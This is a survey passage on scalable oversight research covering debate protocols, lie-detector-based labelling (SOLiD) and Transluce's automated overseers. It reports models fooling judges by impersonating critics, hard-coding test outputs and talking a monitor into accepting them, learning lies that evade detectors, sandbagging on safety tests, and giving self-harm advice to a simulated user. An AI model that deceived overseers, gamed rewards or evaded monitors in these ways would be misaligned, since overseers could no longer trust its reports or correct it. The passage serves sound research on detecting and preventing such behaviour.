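If a judge is going to defer to the stronger models anyway, it may make sense to have them settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a protocol for this. They are at the University of Chicago, Microsoft, Duke and George Washington University, and they took the idea from human mediation:

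1. Two models answer a question independently. The protocol applies if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
3. Each says how confident it now is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

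In the version of debate used for comparison, the same two models also started from their own answers but could not change them. The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which the two models had disagreed and one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Who answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 49.2% |
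| The judge, after reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| The judge, after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But debate did no better in these tests than picking one of the two answers at random, and it did worse than letting the judge read two separately written arguments. Taking the stronger model's first answer would have beaten every protocol in the table.

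The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so it provided little oversight. On one set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer. Accuracy on that set was about 38%, compared with about 57% when the judge read their arguments separately.

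Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly looking for the truth, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if they aren't. A procedure for combining opinions is useful when models are honest, but debate is meant for a system that might be trying to mislead its overseer. Inviting such a system to persuade its only critic would remove the judge's best source of objections. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about 3 percentage points better with debate.

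### People as judges

Most of these experiments used AI judges because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues, most of them at Argentine universities, also tested 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a mistaken view of the subject.

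Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The consultancy group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the noise. This comparison is again flawed because the consultant had to defend the wrong statement half the time. The debate group also started lower and had more to gain. But the debate group's improvement doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy, and it is the best evidence here that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs.

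People were still wrong 42% of the time when choosing between two statements. Pooling the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Developers who plan to replace human judges with weaker models can't assume that debate will help both kinds of judge.

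### Training on the verdicts

A protocol that initially helps a judge may fail once a model has trained against that judge for thousands of rounds. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model called Alice solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, with its verdicts serving as the reward signal. In the debate version, Alice's model also played a critic, Bob, which earned a reward when the judge rejected Alice's solution.

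Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Rewards rose while the accuracy of the answers fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held steady after its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap, or just about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

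The result depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions despite the limit, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics, Alice's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

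Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* studies the same question without training. The model writes several arguments, and the experimenters keep the one most likely to win, which approximates the result of training while using little compute. They measure whether the proposer's answers become more accurate, rather than the judge's. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved the answers in that experiment, but making the critic better at winning added little.

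## FAR.AI: lie detectors that decide which answers get checked

Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't reach the right verdict alone. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety lab, works on scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, where the supervisor is able to judge the answers but lacks the time. It assumes that a careful enough reviewer can tell when an AI system is lying, but that reviewing every answer that carefully is impractical. Its method uses a lie detector to choose which answers the reviewer sees.

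### Why training can reward lying

A hurried labeller may prefer a false claim that a problem is solved to an admission that it isn't. Training then reinforces the false claim, as it would any other mistake in the reward signal.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

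Checking all AI output thoroughly would cost too much. Cundy estimates in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025) that a detailed search for deception in one coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars. Another AI system could read the transcript more cheaply, but FAR.AI's deception team doubts this is enough. For *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the team built a model that cheated on a simple programming problem by writing the expected result of the only test into its code. The model then argued that this was acceptable. A small monitoring model accepted the argument, even though the team had warned it about that kind of cheating.

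The team would rather look inside the model. It argues that a model has to keep track of the truth to lie strategically, so its internal computation should contain some trace of it. ARC made much the same assumption about the predictor in the vault.

### How SOLiD works

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, call the method Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD:

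1. Trusted reviewers label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. A simple classifier learns to tell the two apart from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an answer. This classifier is the lie detector. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
3. Developers run the detector on all the remaining answers. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold goes to a trusted reviewer, and the rest go to ordinary labellers.
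4. The resulting labels train a reward model, which supplies the reward signal for training the AI system.

The detector is not used in step 4, so it can affect the finished model only through the labels. Sampura Research works on the related idea of dividing questions between people and AI by confidence.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 1,600 of the deceptive answers and 400 of the 8,000 honest ones. The trusted reviewers read these 2,000 flagged answers, and the ordinary labellers get the other 8,000, including the 400 lies the detector missed. If the reviewers had picked 2,000 answers at random, they would have found only about 400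 lies.

Cundy and Gleave got a detector with those rates from just 300 training examples. With about 3,000 examples they got a better one, which they could adjust by moving the threshold. Applied to the same 10,000 answers, their approximate rates give:

| Detector | Lies caught | False alarm rate | Answers to review | Lies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples | 80% | 5% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 3,000 examples, high threshold | 68% | 0.1% | 1,368 | 640 |
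| 3,000 examples, medium threshold | 91% | 1% | 1,900 | 180 |
| 3,000 examples, low threshold | 99% | 10% | 2,780 | 20 |

### Honest models and evasive ones

Any detector that misses some lies leaves a reason to tell them. In the 2025 experiments, a formula stood in for both kinds of labeller. It gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that the detector flagged −1. With R standing for these points, the chance of preferring the truth was

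P(truth preferred) = exp(R of truth) / (exp(R of truth) + exp(R of lie))

The simulated ordinary labeller therefore chose a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time, while the simulated trusted reviewer chose a flagged lie only 12% of the time.

With these values, lying earns less than honesty on average when the detector catches more than a third of the lies. If it catches 80%, the average lie earns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn 2 points every time. Cundy and Gleave wanted to know when models learn this.

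FAR.AI's researchers used language models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident, while the deceptive one says the system has been working normally.

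Cundy and Gleave mostly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the labelled pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training favours the higher-scoring ones. A model trained with GRPO can therefore try new kinds of lie and learn which ones get high scores, whereas DPO only uses answers written by others.

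SOLiD could greatly reduce or greatly increase lying, depending on the detector. The original model lied in about 22% of its answers. After GRPO training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, it lied in 8%. With a detector that caught 57%, it lied in 93%, almost always without setting off the detector. A DPO model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), DPO models never lied more than 65% of the time, even with poor detectors.

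Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that a good detector leaves few missed lies in the training data, so the reward model has too few examples to learn what they have in common. When they made this easier to learn by giving the reward model the true point values, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before the trained models became honest. This is a bad sign for larger reward models, which can generally learn from fewer examples.

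The other important factor was a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour, which developers normally use to stop training from producing gibberish. The strongest penalty cut the lying rate from a peak of 95% to about 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies, but the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught 91%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty, a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, and methods like DPO. But they note that developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker penalties, and that methods that let a model explore usually produce more capable models than methods like DPO.

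### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

The 2025 experiments showed no clear trend with size, and the largest model that went through the full training had 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and kept drift from starting behaviour about the same across models to compare sizes fairly.

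They measured undetected deception, the share of a finished model's answers that are lies and don't set off the detector. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but less certain below that, especially for Qwen.

A rate of 14% is still about one answer in seven, and the figure is imprecise. Another model, GPT-4o, classified which answers were lies, and it agreed with human labels in 86% of cases. To compare experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted a lie as detected only if it scored above 0.999. That threshold is high, so the detector might have caught some of the "undetected" lies at the threshold used for labelling. They also ran few experiments on the largest model.

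It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the detector. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the ordinary labellers' preference for lies the detector missed, which should have made the trained models more deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger models offset this effect because they lied less even before reinforcement learning began. In their statistical analysis, this initial honesty usually mattered about as much as the reward model.

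The researchers also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version without trusted reviewers in which every flagged answer gets a low score. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10–20%, about the same as with reviewers. Somebody still has to label the examples that train the detector, but no expensive labelling is needed after that.

The drawback is that training now punishes honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. In an early test, Cundy and Gleave saw lying increase again when the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no such increase, even in a test where the detector flagged up to about half of the honest answers. They still advise developers to use SOLiD-Defer only when false alarms are rare.

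### Unfamiliar answers

In most of these experiments, the detector was trained on the same kind of conversation it later classified. A developer with a new task may have no labelled lies from that task to train on, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets and tested them on DolusChat. MASK contains questions that put a model under pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains simple factual statements.

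The finished models were about as honest as before, but false alarms became much more common. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector trained on DolusChat and set to catch 90% of lies flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on the other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. With the 10,000 answers from the earlier example, an increase from 1.9% to 67% would raise the number of answers the developer pays trusted reviewers to read from 1,952 to 7,160, nearly three-quarters of the total.

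Something similar happened when the detector learned from text by other models but then sorted the trained model's own answers. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it flagged more than half of the honest answers at the settings that caught the most lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's training data to the fine-tuning data and to collect diverse examples.

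Training a detector on diverse lies may not be enough for it to catch new kinds. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to report whether they had lied. They measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training raised this from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and combining several kinds in training didn't help. This suggests that the detectors learned features of particular kinds of lie rather than what lies have in common, though they worked differently from FAR.AI's, so the result may not apply there.

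Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a more serious problem. All three were at AISI, which had also funded the 2025 SOLiD paper. They trained 13 models to hide something, and used each model's written reasoning to check that the model believed the opposite of what it said. One model assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine word forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

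For detectors that use activations or word probabilities, the median accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained lies, with 0.5 being chance. In tests with prompted lies, the detectors had worked better on more capable models, but that is not very reassuring if they fail on lies that come from training, which SOLiD is supposed to prevent.

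Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result that Cundy and Gleave had cited as evidence that detectors are very accurate. The original code set the threshold incorrectly, and fixing it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. Cundy and Gleave's own detector caught a larger share on DolusChat, but 73% is close to the level at which their GRPO models became mostly deceptive.

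### Counting lies and reviews

Progress on this approach means less undetected deception after training for each answer that a trusted reviewer has to read. The reviews have to include the ones needed to train the detector. Cundy and Gleave work this out for 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies. The last column adds what the same number of random checks would catch:

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | Reviews to find those lies | Reviews of flagged answers | Total reviews | Lies caught by as many random checks |
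|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 48,600 | 54,600 | 46% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10,680 | 40,680 | 34% |
| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 | 15% |

When lies are rare, reviewers spend most of their time finding enough of them to train the detector. A worse detector that needs fewer examples can then save reviewers time overall, even though it raises more false alarms. In the last row, random checks would catch too few lies to make honesty the model's better strategy, while SOLiD would still catch 80%. But the calculation assumes that the model doesn't learn to evade the detector.

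Cundy and Gleave also argue that developers need ordinary labellers, rather than trusted labels alone, because ordinary labellers can still tell a useful honest answer from a useless one. DolusChat can't test this, because every pair contains one truthful answer and one lie.

The lies in DolusChat also contradict facts stated in the conversation, so a model that simply read the text could spot them easily. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that such a monitor would do better than their detector here. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what happens to a detector when a model trains on labels the detector has influenced, but little evidence about whether the detector would catch a lie that an overseer couldn't find by reading.

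### Should anyone train against a lie detector?

Many safety researchers think developers should keep lie detectors out of training and use them only to test the finished model. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training rewards a model for passing the detector, the result may be a model that still lies and a detector that no longer works. The same problem can arise when optimising against any measure.

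FAR.AI answers in part that SOLiD uses the detector only for labelling, which puts less pressure on the model to hide its lies from the detector. This helps, but the models that learned to evade the detector in 2025 did so through the labels alone.

FAR.AI's deception team also argues that a model can change its text more easily than its internal workings. The team says that late training rarely creates new internal representations, and that suppressing existing ones tends to make the model less capable. It cites its own experiments on automatically scored tasks, where models showed surprisingly little sign of adapting to detectors. But it also says "the research is not there yet" for using lie detectors to produce aligned models.

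Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends such research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody yet knows whether a model's internals are a worse stand-in than its answers. He also doesn't trust any existing lie detector, so he doubts there is a reliable test to protect. If training did spoil a detector, he thinks developers could probably train a new one on the finished model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained their detector this way, the rate of undetected deception hardly changed.

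A commenter replied to Nanda that AI companies will use any helpful technique until somebody proves that it teaches models to hide things, and that the burden of proof should be reversed. Cundy and Gleave also expect companies to adopt something like SOLiD because it saves money, and they think it is better to study the risks in public first. They recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This works only if the second monitor can catch lies that the first one misses.

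## Transluce: training AI models to examine other models

Transluce, a nonprofit that launched in October 2024, trains AI models to find out how other AI models behave. It wants an overseer that can answer any question about a model, such as when the model underperforms on purpose, with evidence a person can check. FAR.AI's detector, by comparison, checks only whether a given reply is a lie.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes Transluce's founding idea that oversight can keep pace with improving AI systems if specialised models train on vast amounts of safety-relevant data. Models have become very good at mathematics and coding partly because developers can generate endless problems whose answers a computer can check. Transluce is betting that oversight can work the same way, since anyone who can run a model can always run another experiment on it.

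### How close is a system to failing?

Most research on scalable oversight measures whether a model's answers match human judgement or score well on some task. Schwettmann wants to oversee the whole system as people use it. She borrows a principle from Richard Cook, who wrote about failures in complex systems, that running a system without failures requires close contact with failure. Operators need to know how close the system's performance is to breaking down, and which changes push it closer. If a chatbot has never given dangerous advice, its past answers don't show whether it is far from doing so or would do so for a slightly unusual user.

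Transluce divides this measurement into four tasks: defining the behaviour precisely, finding situations that produce it, varying those situations one feature at a time to see which features affect it, and estimating how often such situations come up in real use. The estimates come from real conversations or simulated users. Transluce's *Research* page also lists investigations of failures that have already happened. In September 2026, for example, Transluce reported on AI agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

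### Docent: from a vague worry to a count

People disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so a computer can't count it without a clear definition. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents at work, turns a rough description of a behaviour into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether the behaviour is present. It then applies the rubric to a large set of transcripts. Experts can review the rubric before Docent applies it, and reviewing it takes far less time than reading the transcripts.

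Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) uses the tool to investigate why a newer model scored lower than an older one. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4%. When Transluce ran the test itself, the newer model was 11.4 percentage points behind.

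Transluce paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task, and had a language model explain each failure. It then looked for patterns across tasks and checked the most likely one by querying all the records. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one. It tended to start long processes, such as training a model or installing large software packages, and the instructions did not state the time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points. The whole analysis took less than an hour.

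The timeout rates are good evidence because they come from counting, even though a language model suggested what to count. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence because leaving out tasks with timeouts removes many of the newer model's failures, some of which might have happened even with unlimited time. So Transluce says that timeouts "probably" explain the drop. This case concerns ability rather than safety, but a safety score can mislead in the same way if nobody reads the transcripts behind it.

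### Investigator agents and rare behaviours

Docent finds behaviour that has already occurred in a set of transcripts. Transluce also trains investigator agents to search for prompts that bring out behaviour that hasn't shown up yet. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, a 2025 paper on the method, the target is either an exact piece of text that the subject model (the one being examined) has to produce or a description in ordinary language, which a judge model applies to each reply.

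In one case Schwettmann describes, the investigator learned to write as an anxious, depressed user, and the subject, a Qwen model, advised the user to injure themselves. Such prompts are hard to find, but anyone who reads the reply can see that it is harmful.

Training an investigator is difficult when the behaviour is rare. The investigator writes a prompt, the subject replies, the judge scores the reply, and training reinforces prompts that score well. If the behaviour appears in one reply in a million, nearly every attempt scores zero, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

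Transluce gets around this with a second model, the proposal model, which writes replies that show the behaviour. The subject doesn't have to produce those replies. It is enough to calculate how likely it would have been to write them. This gives a score called the propensity bound, which Steinhardt writes as follows for a prompt x and a reply y:

propensity bound = average of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ × J(x, y)]

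Here p is the subject's probability of writing the reply, q is the proposal model's, and J is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The number λ sets how much the judge's score counts. The average is over prompts and replies from the models doing the searching.

In an invented example, a prompt brings out the behaviour once in a million replies, and the proposal model writes only replies that show it, in the same proportions as the subject. It therefore writes each such reply a million times as often as the subject does, so log p − log q is log(1/1,000,000), or about −13.8. Changing a few words of the prompt makes the behaviour ten times as common and raises the figure to −11.5. A thousand ordinary samples from either prompt would almost certainly not include the behaviour, but the bound shows that the second prompt is better at bringing it out.

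A real proposal model will be less accurate, which can only lower the bound. If λ is large and the judge is reliable, the bound therefore gives a minimum for how often the behaviour occurs with a given prompt. ARC's work on rare events has a similar purpose but tries to calculate the frequency from the network's weights. Transluce's method needs only the probabilities that the subject assigns to particular replies. Outsiders can get these probabilities for models whose weights are public, but otherwise they depend on the developer to provide them.

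Neither the search nor the bound measures how often real users write such prompts, so Transluce also needs user data or simulated users.

### Asking questions about activations

Two more of Transluce's tools work from the subject's activations, as FAR.AI's detectors do, but they answer questions in ordinary language.

Transluce introduced predictive concept decoders in December 2025. Each decoder has two parts that are trained together. The first reduces the activations of the model being examined to a short list of active concepts, and the second answers questions about that model using only the list. A person can therefore read the list to see what an answer might be based on.

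*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the subject model with some additional training, which receives the subject's activations along with a question. The paper uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. It takes activations from three depths in the network and asks the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the last option.

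Oracles can learn mostly from text that supplies its own answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe it credits to Choi and colleagues, with 4,500 training steps of 64 examples each, or 288,000 examples in all:

| What the oracle learns to do | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about how the subject models its user | 37.5% |
| Predict surrounding text on ordinary web pages | 37.5% |
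| Predict the subject's reply | 20% |
| Predict the next step of the subject's written reasoning | 5% |

Researchers can check the last three kinds of answer against real text, but they have no such text for questions about what the subject believes. Good scores in training therefore don't guarantee honest answers to such questions. ARC's reporter has the same problem.

An oracle can also share the faults of the model it examines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with one model fixated on Italian food and another fixated on military submarines. They trained an oracle on each. Both oracles were worse at detecting their own base model's fixation, though each could still detect the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that had each learned a secret word. This is a serious weakness in an overseer, which should find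 such quirks.

Researchers are trying to understand and fix these problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots by comparing oracles that differ only in which model supplied their training activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues work on oracles that read several layers at once, and make a first attempt to measure an oracle's uncertainty by checking whether its repeated answers agree. For now, an oracle's answer is best treated as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

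### Turning a question into a program

Experiments are central to *Foundation Models for Oversight*, the plan that Steinhardt published in July 2026. It proposes a single overseer that could do the work of all these tools. A user would ask a question in ordinary language, and the overseer would turn it into a short program that runs an experiment on the model being examined. The overseer would then suggest inputs that should produce a particular result, and the user could check them by running the program.

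The main example is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can, for instance to hide a dangerous ability during a safety test. To find out when the subject sandbags, the program does the following:

1. It takes a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding tasks that might come from a benchmark.
2. It has Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 tasks that fit the description.
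3. It gives each task to the subject twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
4. It has a judge, the smaller model Qwen3-32B, rate the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
5. It subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and prints whether the difference is more than 1.5.
6. It prints the description of the tasks.

Suppose the replies average 7.4 without the label and 5.6 with it. The difference is 1.8, so the program prints "True" and then the description.

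Each run of the program tests whether the subject sandbags on one described kind of task. The user wants to start from "the subject sandbags" and find the kinds of task on which it does so. Language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text, so the description comes last, after the test result. An overseer that reads "True" and predicts the next line is therefore answering the user's question, even though the program chose the description before it ran the test.

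An ideal overseer would follow Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common each description is by how often it leads to sandbagging. The table shows this with invented numbers:

| Kind of task | Share of training inputs | Chance of a difference above 1.5 | Share of all such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding | 90% | 1% | 27% |
| Computer security | 9% | 20% | 55% |
| Laboratory biology | 1% | 60% | 18% |

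The overseer would name computer security most often, although the subject sandbags far more reliably on biology. If the three kinds of task were equally common in training, biology would make up 74% of the sandbagging cases. The answer therefore depends on the mix of training inputs, and Steinhardt warns that an unnatural mix could lead to poor inferences. The original question was also about "important" situations, and the most common ones may not be the most important.

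Steinhardt's general claim, the oversight-as-inference hypothesis, is that any well-defined question about overseeing a model amounts to inferring some outputs of such a program from others. He supports it by writing programs for quite different questions. One looks for a hidden objective by checking whether the subject's replies advance some goal and whether the subject denies pursuing that goal when asked.

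Another program tests whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, which Reppert and colleagues at Ought questioned. The overseer writes reasoning that leads to a different answer, and the program substitutes it for the original. If the subject still usually gives its original answer, the original reasoning probably didn't produce that answer.

### A billion experiments

Steinhardt wants to train the overseer on about 100,000 programs. He estimates that at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning are available online, and that each describes about ten experiments. An AI system would read the description of each experiment and write a program for it. With about 10,000 inputs per program, the training data would contain a billion examples and roughly a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers have used about that much text to train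 general models with tens of billions of parameters.

The AI system can change a paper's experiment rather than reproduce it exactly. In Steinhardt's example, Claude reads about a method for finding the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy. It then writes a program that applies the method to a different model, at a different layer and with questions of its own. The program's output is used as the correct answer for training, which is why Steinhardt says this data "can never be 'wrong'".

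Running the experiments would be a large job. The sandbagging program needs 40 replies from the subject each time it runs. If the others needed as many, the full set would take 40 billion replies, and programs that retrain the subject would need much more computation. Steinhardt also says that methods for choosing good inputs still need testing. Inputs invented by a model may have too little variety, while real text can be hard to adapt to a program's needs.

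The plan has five stages, each with a result that should appear before the next one starts:

| Stage | Training examples | Size of overseer (parameters) | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few separate tasks | about 10,000 | 1–8 billion | Predictions improve steadily, and easy behaviours become easier to find |
| 2. About 100 tasks together | about 100,000 | 8–30 billion | Training on many tasks improves results on each one |
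| 3. No extra training for each task | 1–10 million | 30–100 billion | The overseer beats simple methods, then the specialised ones from stage 1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning to find behaviours | – | – | Results at least approach those of evolutionary search with the same computation |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | – | – | Training on all of them beats training on one |

The plan follows the example of GPT-1 to GPT-4, where overall prediction improved smoothly but ability at individual tasks often stayed at chance level until the model reached a certain size. Steinhardt therefore wants to measure performance on easy, medium and hard tasks at every stage. On the hardest tasks, the success rate may stay at zero for a long time, so a rising propensity bound would be the first sign of progress.

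The fourth stage addresses narrow targets. In a hypothetical run, the overseer must find prompts that make the subject switch languages without being asked. It first requests an answer that is half in Spanish, which the judge scores 0.09 because the switch was requested. A question about a Spanish proverb scores 0.44. The overseer then tries a family of prompts about ideas closely tied to another language, such as the Portuguese word "saudade", and reaches 0.66. Forcing odd replies would raise the judge's score further but lower the bound, because the subject would rarely write them.

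After these stages, the overseer would learn to answer ordinary questions. Most examples would come from a language model that restates each program as a question. People would write and rate other examples.

### Scaling laws

Transluce measures progress by whether an overseer's predictions match the programs' output, and whether they improve predictably with more computation, following a formula called a scaling law. Transluce can create an answer to a new question by running an experiment, however capable the subject is, which is an advantage over most of the field's reliance on existing answer keys.

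In August 2026, Transluce published *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation*, followed a day later by a study of activation oracles for models with a trillion parameters. In exact string elicitation, the investigator has to find a prompt that makes the subject produce a particular piece of text. A computer can check the result by comparing the output with the target text, so no judge is needed. But harmful advice can take many forms, so improvement on exact strings doesn't guarantee the same improvement on the behaviours that matter most.

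In a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) reported overseers with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, about ten times the largest size in the table above. Transluce can therefore already train models big enough for its plan. But the stages also depend on results, and the hardest to reach may be the one where a general overseer beats specialised ones without extra training.

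*Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* followed in November. The task is to predict how additional training will change a model, which developers would like to know before they train because the effects can be surprising. In one case from Steinhardt's plan, training on certain data about birds makes a model talk as if it were living before 1900. Two days before the paper came out, Transluce had published a method for mass-producing data with such side effects, which could supply plenty of difficult test cases.

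Work at Google DeepMind shows why looking through the training data isn't enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models trained on another model's replies. They found small sets of prompts that passed on unwanted traits, including a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test. Removing those prompts from the training data did not remove the traits, but replacing the replies to them with a different model's did. They still don't know which features of the data are responsible.

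Predicting such effects is also hard for people. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* describes a contest, run by megasilverfist (2026), in which entrants predicted how training a model to show more or less of one trait would change others, across 24 traits. The score measured how well the predicted ranking of effects matched the real one. Zero meant no useful information, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The best entry scored 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how the organisers treated blank predictions. Transluce didn't take part, but the contest shows how much a trained overseer could improve on human theories.

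### Does the program ask the right question?

The oversight-as-inference hypothesis applies only to questions that can be well-defined. If someone finds a question that no program captures, a defender can reply that it wasn't well-defined, so it is hard to see what would refute the hypothesis. The practical concern is how much of the original question the program leaves out.

The sandbagging program measures the effect of a label. A model that recognises test questions by their style may deliberately underperform with or without the label. Its two averages would then be equal, and the program would print "False". That output would go into the training data as a correct record of the experiment, but it would be the wrong answer to the user's question. Similarly, a model with a hidden objective might act on it only when the stakes are real, and generated tasks may never reproduce those conditions.

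Steinhardt's partial answer is that programs can call the overseer itself, so simple concepts can become parts of more complicated ones. A better sandbagging test might first use the overseer to find the activations that correspond to "this is a test", then change them directly instead of adding a label. The test would then depend on whether those are the right activations, which a program can at least investigate.

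Someone still has to decide whether a program fits the question. Steinhardt wants people who had no part in the training to rate the programs and explanations as accurate for most questions. That is a reasonable first target, but people may approve a convincing program that leaves out something important, just as they approve convincing answers. The overseer may also get most questions right but miss the most important ones.

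The plan opens with five questions. Steinhardt writes programs for four of them, but not for the question of whether a model is reward hacking on a particular input or really trying to solve the task. An engineer approving a large code change would probably ask that question first.

### Judges inside the programs

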